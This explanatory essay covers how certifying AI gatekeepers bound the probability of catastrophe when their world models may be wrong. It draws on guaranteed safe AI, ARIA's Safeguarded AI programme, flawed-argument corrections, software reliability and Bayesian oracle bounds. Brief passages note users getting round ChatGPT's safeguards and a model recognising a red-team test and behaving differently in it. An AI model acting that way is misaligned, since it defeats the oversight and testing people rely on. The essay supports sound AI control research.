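# Bounding the probability of catastrophe when the world model may be wrong

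## Certifying AI, world models and what a risk bound claims

A certifying AI, sometimes called a gatekeeper or guardrail, approves or rejects another AI system's actions. It uses a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. For each proposed action, it computes from this model a number that the probability of a specified harm should not exceed, and it approves the action only if that number is below an agreed threshold. The number, together with the assumptions behind it, is called a risk bound.

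The bound is calculated from the world model, so if the model omits the mechanism that causes the harm, the bound can be far too low even when every step of the calculation is correct. Climate scientists have long faced this problem. They assign probabilities to future outcomes using models they know are incomplete. They run many models, weight them, compare them with current measurements, and report results on agreed scales of likelihood and confidence. A certifying AI might borrow some of these methods, though many of the harms it would have to bound have never happened.

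### The guaranteed safe AI design

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea, starting from the limits of testing. Developers mostly check AI models by trying them on sets of questions and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer an approach closer to structural engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

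The design has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier shows, by a proof or a probability bound, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The definition sets a demanding standard for the world model, which should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them by allowing for more than can really happen. If the model errs only in that direction, its errors can only make the bounds too high.

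The authors rank world models by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models from the scientific literature.
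- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

The top level of this scale, which covers all conceivable worlds, has limited use against physical harm, because for any switch there is a conceivable world in which flipping it kills somebody. It is better suited to properties of a program or a sensor than to physical consequences. The authors expect real systems to mix levels, with strict models of engineered parts and looser models of people. For people, they suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities and having the verifier check each one.

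Verifiers also have a scale, from 0 to 10. At Level 9, the verifier produces a sound bound, which means that the true probability of failure under the world model cannot exceed it.

### One action, from proposal to certificate

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses the electricity grid as its example. Grid operators keep backup plants running at partial load to cover sudden shortfalls, which is expensive and wastes renewable power. Suppose an AI controller proposes to switch off one such gas plant for an hour and rely on batteries.

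Engineers first write the specification by turning a requirement such as "never let voltage drop below this level" into equations. Because chance plays a part, they also set a tolerance, such as a probability of at most one in a million that voltage leaves its safe band during the hour. The world model contains the equations of power flow, the behaviour of the batteries, failure rates for lines and transformers, and probability distributions for demand, wind and sunshine.

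The verifier now needs an argument that links the two. The original plan for the British research programme on such systems, which Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI*, lists several kinds of certificate that could serve. One kind, the supermartingale certificate, works roughly as follows. An AI searches for a function $V$ that gives each state $x$ of the grid a danger score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value one step ahead, computed with the world model $M$, must never exceed its present value. A standard result in probability, Ville's inequality, then gives

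$$P_M(\text{grid ever becomes unsafe} \mid \text{action}) \le V(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the state of the grid now. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler in a fair or losing game, who starts with a stake of $V(x_0)$ and has at most that chance of ever holding 1. If $V(x_0)$ is four in ten million, the action passes.

Finding $V$ may take an enormous search, but a small, separate program can check it much more easily, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. After approval, operators keep comparing incoming data with the model, and a backup controller can take over if the two diverge.

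The subscript $M$ means that every average in the certificate is taken under the model. The certificate therefore establishes nothing about the actual grid unless we also assume that the grid behaves as $M$ describes, or at least no worse. Dalrymple likewise says that the guarantee holds only in a setting consistent with the mathematical model.

### Chance, parameters and structure

That premise can fail in different ways, as an example with two electrical transformers shows. Suppose either transformer can carry the load alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing on a hot day.

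Even if the figure is exactly right, nobody can tell whether a transformer will fail tomorrow. That uncertainty is due to chance, and the model represents it with a probability.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an estimate from maintenance records, and the real rate might be 1 in 500. This is uncertainty about a parameter value, and more records will narrow it.

The model may also be wrong about whether the two failures are independent. This is structural uncertainty, or doubt about the form of the model, meaning its variables, mechanisms and equations. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant parts each fail with probability at most $1/n$, and independently, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$, which here is one in a million. But if the same heatwave overheats both, the probability of losing both can be as high as 1 in 1,000. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore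 make the joint figure a thousand times too low, whereas a parameter error that halved each failure rate would make it four times too low.

Dalrymple describes a similar accident, in which a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of renewables. Dalrymple uses the example to show the weakness of testing, since testers may never try that combination, but modellers may also leave it out of the world model.

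### Misspecification, realizability and vacuous bounds

Suppose the certifying AI assigns a prior probability to each model on a list of candidates and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The updated probabilities form the posterior. Some Bayesian bounds on harm depend on realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is on the list and has a positive prior probability. Misspecification means that no model on the list is the true process.

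If every candidate model treats transformer failures as independent and the models differ only in the failure rate, the list is misspecified whenever heat links the failures. More data will sharpen the estimate of the rate but can't move the posterior onto a model with linked failures, because the list doesn't contain one.

Taken literally, any list of grid models is misspecified, since no tractable set of equations reproduces a real grid. A risk bound is still safe to use if the model's errors overstate the risk. For example, a model in which transformers fail together more often than they really do gives a safe bound on joint failure.

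This kind of caution can make a bound vacuous, meaning true but too high to guide any decision. If the model allows any number of transformers to fail at once and every household to switch on everything at the same moment, the bound may climb to 0.3, or to 1, and "at most 1" is true of every event. A certifying AI that got such bounds for everything would block every action, including the decision to leave the gas plant running, which carries risks of its own. Designers can get lower, more useful bounds by shortening the list of models, but those bounds are more likely to be false.

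There are also two ways to handle a list of alternatives. The Bayesian treatment assigns a probability to each one, while the Knightian treatment, named after the economist Frank Knight, assigns none, so a bound has to hold for every alternative separately. The Bayesian treatment works well for parameter values but less well for model structures, because modellers can assign prior probabilities only to structures they have thought of. The Knightian treatment is also limited to those structures.

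### Why catastrophes are the hard case

When mishaps are common, their recorded frequency can show that a model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If the failure rate per mile is $p$, the chance of $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the bound has to be about $3/n$, or three failures per million miles.

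Dalrymple notes that nuclear regulation often sets a stricter standard, requiring a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. By the same reasoning, showing this from experience alone with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 system-years without a failure. A maker of small identical devices might collect that many, but the operator of a national grid can't. The blackout of April 2025 was the most severe in the history of both Spain and Portugal, so an estimate of how often such events happen there would rest on a single case. For a catastrophe without precedent there are no cases, so the probability has to come from the model.

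Records also become outdated as conditions change. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create conditions unlike those in which it was tested.

They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. One of their answers is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only about 90%. To reach the nuclear standard, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in a billion, and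 the proof provides no way to check whether it is.

Another answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate world model, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to be enough, because a risk bound requires accuracy about every way harm could happen, not just about the steps of one plan. Humans might also be unable to audit the dangerous AI's model. A stronger point is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

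### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest test of these ideas in the sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted early demonstrations in areas that were "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and good measurements. The areas also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions would not make the forecast unreliable. These criteria favour problems with little structural uncertainty, but the candidate areas ranged from power dispatch to epidemiology and climate prediction.

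The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had called off its search for a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have built seemed likely to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In her programme thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann redirects the £18 million set aside for machine learning to mathematical tooling, meaning languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turns to strengthening society's resilience. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and ARIA has dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, according to its *Safeguarded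 AI* page.

Software is easier to verify because the code is already a formal object. But the formal model can still fail to match the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

AI now produces computer-checked proofs of major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026), so proving a claim about a model is a smaller obstacle than making the model match the world. Mathematicians had an agreed statement of that hypothesis to prove, but there is no agreed formal statement of a national grid, let alone of harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually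 well formed but often wrong in meaning, so proofs based on them risk giving false assurance. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up.

The 2026 thesis keeps the original requirement that the modelling language handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker property, because a model in which the two transformers always fail independently is consistent even if the real transformers can fail together.

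## How doubt about a calculation limits the small probabilities it can support

The certificate for switching off the gas plant bounded the probability of unsafe voltage at four in ten million, provided the real grid behaves no worse than the model. To get a probability for the real grid, we also need to know how likely that condition is to fail, and how likely unsafe voltage is if it does.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

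Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for catastrophes of any kind. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, and let $A$ mean that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Their starting point is that a risk assessment only ever supplies $P(X \mid A)$, because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Experts are fallible, so there is some probability $q = P(\neg A)$ that the argument is unsound. The rest follows from the laws of probability:

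$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X \mid A) + q\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

Suppose a model gives one in a billion, and the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand. The result then depends almost wholly on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed:

| $P(X \mid \neg A)$ | Overall probability $P(X)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
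| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000, which makes the overall probability a thousand times the model's figure. If the model were refined until it gave one in a trillion, the overall probability would stay almost the same.

The correction matters only when the estimate is very small and the stakes are very high. It makes little difference whether a 10% risk is really 10.001%, or whether a house has an extra one-in-a-million chance of catching fire, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths matters a great deal. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, draws the same distinction between the confidence an argument assigns to its conclusion and the lower confidence that is reasonable given that the argument may be wrong.

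### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate ($T$ fails), the model built from it may be inadequate ($M$ fails), or somebody may have miscalculated ($C$ fails). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, as Newtonian mechanics is for many purposes. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

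$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

An estimate can be wrong because of an error in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying physics, but their model neglected reactions of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

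The evidence on error rates comes from other fields. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These rates are loose proxies for the chance that a safety argument is flawed, because many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying that might not alter a safety conclusion, and retraction rates exclude flaws that nobody notices. They support one in a thousand only as a reasonable guess at the chance that a careful argument is flawed.

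A certifying AI with a small, trustworthy proof checker can make $P(C)$ very close to 1, but it doesn't change the probabilities of $T$ and $M$. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out this limit of formal proofs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

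A good track record would reduce doubt about a method only slowly. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and we began with no opinion about its reliability, the 1993 paper gives the probability of success next time as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Even if someone could confirm that 1,000 earlier certificates were sound, the probability that the next one is unsound would still be about one in a thousand.

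### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. They calculated from the survival of the stars that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

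That calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. This is more than a million times the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

The safety case did contain a flaw that expert review had missed. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this, using a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The correction gave no reason to think the collider more dangerous. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is one reason why $P(X \mid \neg A)$ may be far below 1.

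The concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was black holes. Physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a leading safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, an overall probability that small would require $P(X \mid \neg A)$ to be below $10^{-36}$, and nobody could know that it was.

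Ord and colleagues instead asked what would make the risk acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, $P(X)$ must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ must be below 0.15%. They offered the numbers as an illustration and concluded that the safety report needed further work on these quantities before it could settle whether the risk was acceptable.

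### Conservative claims about software

Engineers who assess safety-critical software reached a matching result using a different method. An expert might be 99% confident that a shutdown system fails on at most one in a million demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. What single probability of failure can the expert safely use in the calculation for the whole plant?

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, answer by taking the worst beliefs compatible with what the expert has said. The expert has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is at most $y$. In the worst case, it is exactly $y$ if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so

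$$P(\text{failure on the next demand}) \le (1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

With $x = 0.01$ and $y$ at one in a million, the bound is about 1%. Making $y$ smaller barely lowers the bound, because it can never be less than the doubt $x$. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true value is below 1 in 10,000.

This is the equation of Ord and colleagues with $P(X \mid \neg A)$ set to 1, except that $x$ is a narrower kind of doubt than $P(\neg A)$. It includes only the cases in which the actual failure probability exceeds $y$, whereas $P(\neg A)$ also includes flawed arguments that happen to reach a true conclusion.

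The British nuclear industry faced this problem in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B reactor. The original safety case required the main protection system's software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. Reviewers reassessed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

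Bishop and colleagues also show how testing without failures lowers the bound. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the software fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the safe figure is about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.057%, because very unreliable software would probably have failed by then. But it can't fall below the original 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) unless the expert also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

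When the same method is applied to 99% confidence in a figure of one in a million, roughly 3,700 demands without a failure lower the bound from 1% to about two in a million. That is a large improvement for modest effort, but the expert needs good grounds for the initial 99%, the harm must be one that could have appeared in the trials, and the trials must be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites results showing that small departures from independence can change such conclusions considerably.

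Engineers have turned the idea into a deployment policy for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators limit exposure at first and expand it as safe driving improves the conservative predictions. The approach suits harms that a society can survive and learn from.

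### What testing alone can show

Without prior confidence, testing takes far longer. The 95% bound that applied to the driverless miles comes from setting $(1-p)^N$, the chance of $N$ independent trials without a failure, to 5% and solving for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million. Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers recognise every failure.

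Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft. If the probability that software fails on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, its mean time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the way reliability improves as programmers remove bugs doesn't help much either. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

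Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t_0$. Such an observer must therefore watch the system run for a billion hours without failing before expecting it to run for a billion more. Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate very large numbers of trials, but their 2011 paper notes that the simulator and the program that judges the results are then open to doubt. They also say they did not set a universal numerical limit, since the feasible amount of evidence differs from one system to another.

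Tests of AI models follow the same arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, so a common benchmark of 520 prompts is large enough. Much lower harm rates are harder to test. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless responses shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Better tests can provide more evidence than larger ones. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a passive benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But this calculation requires knowing those success rates, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

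### What to assume if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues admit that $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is the hardest term to estimate. They argue that when the model gives one in a billion, the true value could be much higher but hardly any lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the model suggests.

A sensible starting value seems to be the probability we would give the catastrophe if we had never seen the argument. Operators of the gas plant can look up how often similar switching has caused trouble, and that record is useful even if the model is wrong. For a catastrophe without precedent, we have to base the value on our judgement of whether any plausible mechanism exists.

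Always assuming that catastrophe is certain if the model is wrong would rule out almost every action. Critics raise this objection to the whole approach, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The same reply applies to any decision in which refusing also carries a risk, such as leaving the gas plant on. Such decisions depend on the difference between the two probabilities, and some of the doubt about the model affects both equally. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat makes a tiny probability decisive. It replies that the probabilities people actually claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

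### Whether the regress of doubt ends

An estimate of how likely an argument is to be flawed may itself be flawed, and Ord and colleagues apply this point to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take the model's one in a billion at face value. The 10% chance that they are right still gives an overall probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the model's figure.

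Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, defends a solution to the general regress that starts from the idea that good reasons are usually probabilistic. A small calculation shows why this helps. Let $B$ mean that our assessment of argument $A$ is sound. If $A$ has a 99.9% chance of being sound when $B$ is true and a 50% chance when $B$ is false, then

$$P(A) = 0.5 + 0.499\,P(B).$$

A change in $P(B)$ therefore changes $P(A)$ by only about half as much. If $B$ depends on a further assessment in the same way, and that assessment on another, each level has about half the influence of the one before, and after ten levels the influence is below 0.001. The series converges to $P(A) \approx 0.998$, so the infinite regress only doubles the original doubt, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The limit is determined by the 99.9% and the 50%, which someone had to supply.

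### Whether independent arguments can be multiplied

A more practical way to reduce doubt is to find a second argument. If two arguments for safety each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues cite the LHC analysis as a good example. Its arguments were that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if stable, neutral ones could quickly consume the Earth, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

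Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the arguments fail independently. If they share a premise that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, not the 1 in a million that multiplication gives. Software engineers learned this when they had separate teams write the same program and took the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, a system running once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

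John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the assumption held. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. Independence at very low failure rates is also impossible to confirm by experiment. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, even though that rate might be a thousand times what it would be under independence.

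Multiplying probabilities is easier to justify when one safeguard is simple enough that it may have no design faults. Suppose a complex controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and engineers see a 1 in 100 chance that its backup switch has a fault in its logic. Leaving aside worn-out hardware, the pair can fail only if the controller fails and the switch is faulty. Whether the switch has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a demand that is hard for the controller can't make a switch fault more likely, and the probability that both fail is at most one in a million. The engineers' doubts about the two parts still have to be unrelated, and they need a reason for the 1 in 100 estimate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend gathering evidence about whether a system is free of faults, because proofs and careful design are more direct evidence of that than of a particular failure rate.

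## The Bayesian bound when one candidate model is true

Ord and colleagues had to guess the chance that a safety argument is unsound from error rates in other fields. A certifying AI can include some of that doubt in its own calculation if it keeps many world models and uses data to weight them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives risk bounds that such a system could compute. All the bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true process is among the candidate models and has a positive prior probability.

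### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues start by imagining a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. The committee has to judge whether an action is safe. If the members vote with equal weights, they average their harm probabilities, and the result can be far too low when the correct member is in the minority. If they instead adopt the highest harm probability any member gives, they can't understate the risk, because that figure is at least as high as the correct member's.

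If the committee takes the highest figure, one alarmist can block everything. But real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so the committee can rank them by posterior probability, which is proportional to a theory's prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. It can then ignore theories that are too implausible. The mathematical results show how far down the ranking the committee has to go.

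Suppose a certifying AI must decide whether operators may switch off the gas plant on a hot day, and the harm in question is a blackout. It has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: the two transformers fail independently | 0.90 | 1 in a million |
| Heat: hot weather makes both fail together | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Relay: switching off the plant trips a faulty relay half the time | 0.01 | 0.5 |

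The average, weighted by the posteriors, is

$$0.90 \times 10^{-6} + 0.09 \times 10^{-3} + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.005.$$

Almost all of the average comes from the relay theory. The average is about a hundred times too low if that theory is true, and about 5,000 times too high if the independence theory is true.

### When the data are independent

The simpler of the two main results applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior of the true theory $\tau^*$ then tends to 1 as data accumulate, provided no two theories on the list are the same distribution. From some number of observations $N$ onward, the true theory has the highest posterior.

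From then on, there is a simple recipe for a risk bound. For a proposed action $x$ and data $D$, multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm $H$ under that theory, and pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product. Then

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

The bound holds because the product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for the true theory, while the posterior of $\tilde\tau$ is no larger. The harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ must therefore be at least as large as under the true theory.

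In the gas plant example, the relay theory has the largest product, 0.005, so the bound is 0.5. If the relay theory's posterior were only 1 in 10,000, its product would be 0.00005. The heat theory's product, 0.00009, would then be the largest, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000, which is far too low if the relay theory is true. This doesn't contradict the result, which holds only once the true theory has a higher posterior than its rivals. However, the result gives no value for $N$, and an observer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the top-ranked theory is true.

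Gathering enough evidence to identify the true model can take a long time. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth over a rival rises on average by the KL divergence between them, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another. A gain of 6.9 nats multiplies the odds by 1,000. Suppose the true probability of an accident is one in a million per hour, a rival theory puts it at one in a billion, and the two agree about everything else. Each hour without an accident then slightly favours the rival theory until the first accident occurs. The divergence is about 0.000006 nats per hour, so gaining 6.9 nats takes more than 130 years on average.

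Theories are much easier to tell apart when they also make different predictions about everyday events. If the heat theory is true, failures of a single transformer should cluster on the hottest days, and maintenance records could show this before both transformers ever fail together.

### When the data depend on what came before

Independent observations are an unrealistic assumption for a certifying AI. Demand on a grid changes from year to year, and the actions the AI approves affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results that allow each observation to depend on all earlier ones.

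The true theory may now never reach the top of the ranking. It can also lose weight through bad luck, when events happen that it made improbable. But it is unlikely to lose very much. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^* \mid \text{data so far}) \ge \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad \text{at all times.}$$

If the true model starts with a prior of 1 in 3, for example, there is at most a 1% chance that its posterior ever drops below 1 in 300.

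Like the supermartingale certificate for the grid, the proof uses a quantity that never rises on average. Here that quantity is $W$, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so $W$ grows when that probability falls.

A coin flip shows why $W$ doesn't grow on average. Suppose the true theory gives heads a probability of 50%, but the posterior-weighted average over all theories gives 70%. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies $W$ by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If it lands tails, the multiplier is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Heads and tails are equally likely under the true theory, so the multiplier averages 1. The same holds for any set of outcomes, because averaging under the true theory cancels that theory's probabilities and leaves a sum of predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

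By Ville's inequality, the chance that $W$ ever grows to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is then at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy, wait for that rise, and make money on average.

The guarantee also cannot be improved much without further assumptions. For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and its only rival has 90%. The rival gives a particular first observation a probability of 100%, the true theory gives it 5%, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, as it does 5% of the time, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.55%, just above the floor of 0.5%, and later data cannot raise it.

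### From plausible theories to a risk bound

Given a cutoff $\alpha$, the certifying AI ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is kept at all times. Whenever the true theory is kept, the highest harm probability that any kept theory assigns is a valid risk bound.

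In the gas plant example, the heat theory stays in the set if $\alpha$ is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. The relay theory stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01. If all three theories started with a prior of 1 in 3, two choices of $\alpha$ give these results:

| Cutoff $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Risk bound | Guaranteed probability that the truth always stays in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | independence, heat | 1 in 1,000 | about 85% |
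| 0.005 | all three | 0.5 | about 98.5% |

The last column shows $\delta$, which is $\alpha$ divided by the prior, or 0.15 and 0.015 here. A single $\delta$ covers every action the AI will ever check. This is an advantage over the guarantee of Dalrymple and colleagues, where a small chance of model error at each step accumulates over a year of operation.

Anyone who accepts the posteriors in the first table believes there is a 1% chance that the relay theory is true, and so a 99% chance that the bound of 1 in 1,000 is correct today. The 85% figure is lower because it has to hold whichever of the three theories is true, before anyone has seen the data, and for the whole future.

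A weaker version of the bound needs no ranking. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In the example, this gives 0.1 at 85% and a vacuous bound of 1 at 98.5%. With a smaller prior, it can be far above 1. Bengio and colleagues consider the ranked version much more useful, although they warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

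### The price of a broad prior

Three theories are too few for a real grid. Designers would want a very long list, so that it credibly includes the true theory, but the prior probabilities have to add up to 1, so most theories on a long list get tiny priors.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so that each extra bit halves it. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would have a prior of about $2^{-100}$. That is generous, since 100 bits is about a dozen characters of plain text. For a guarantee of 99%, $\alpha$ has to be below

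$$0.01 \times 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-33}.$$

Such a cutoff admits theories that nobody would take seriously. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.9, the general limit on the size of the set is about $10^{31}$ members.

The effect on theories that predict badly is less severe than this suggests. Suppose a rival starts with the same prior as the true theory, which now has nearly all the posterior. The rival drops out once the data favour the true theory by about 74 nats, compared with 3 nats when $\alpha$ is 0.05. This takes roughly 25 times as much data, which may be feasible to collect.

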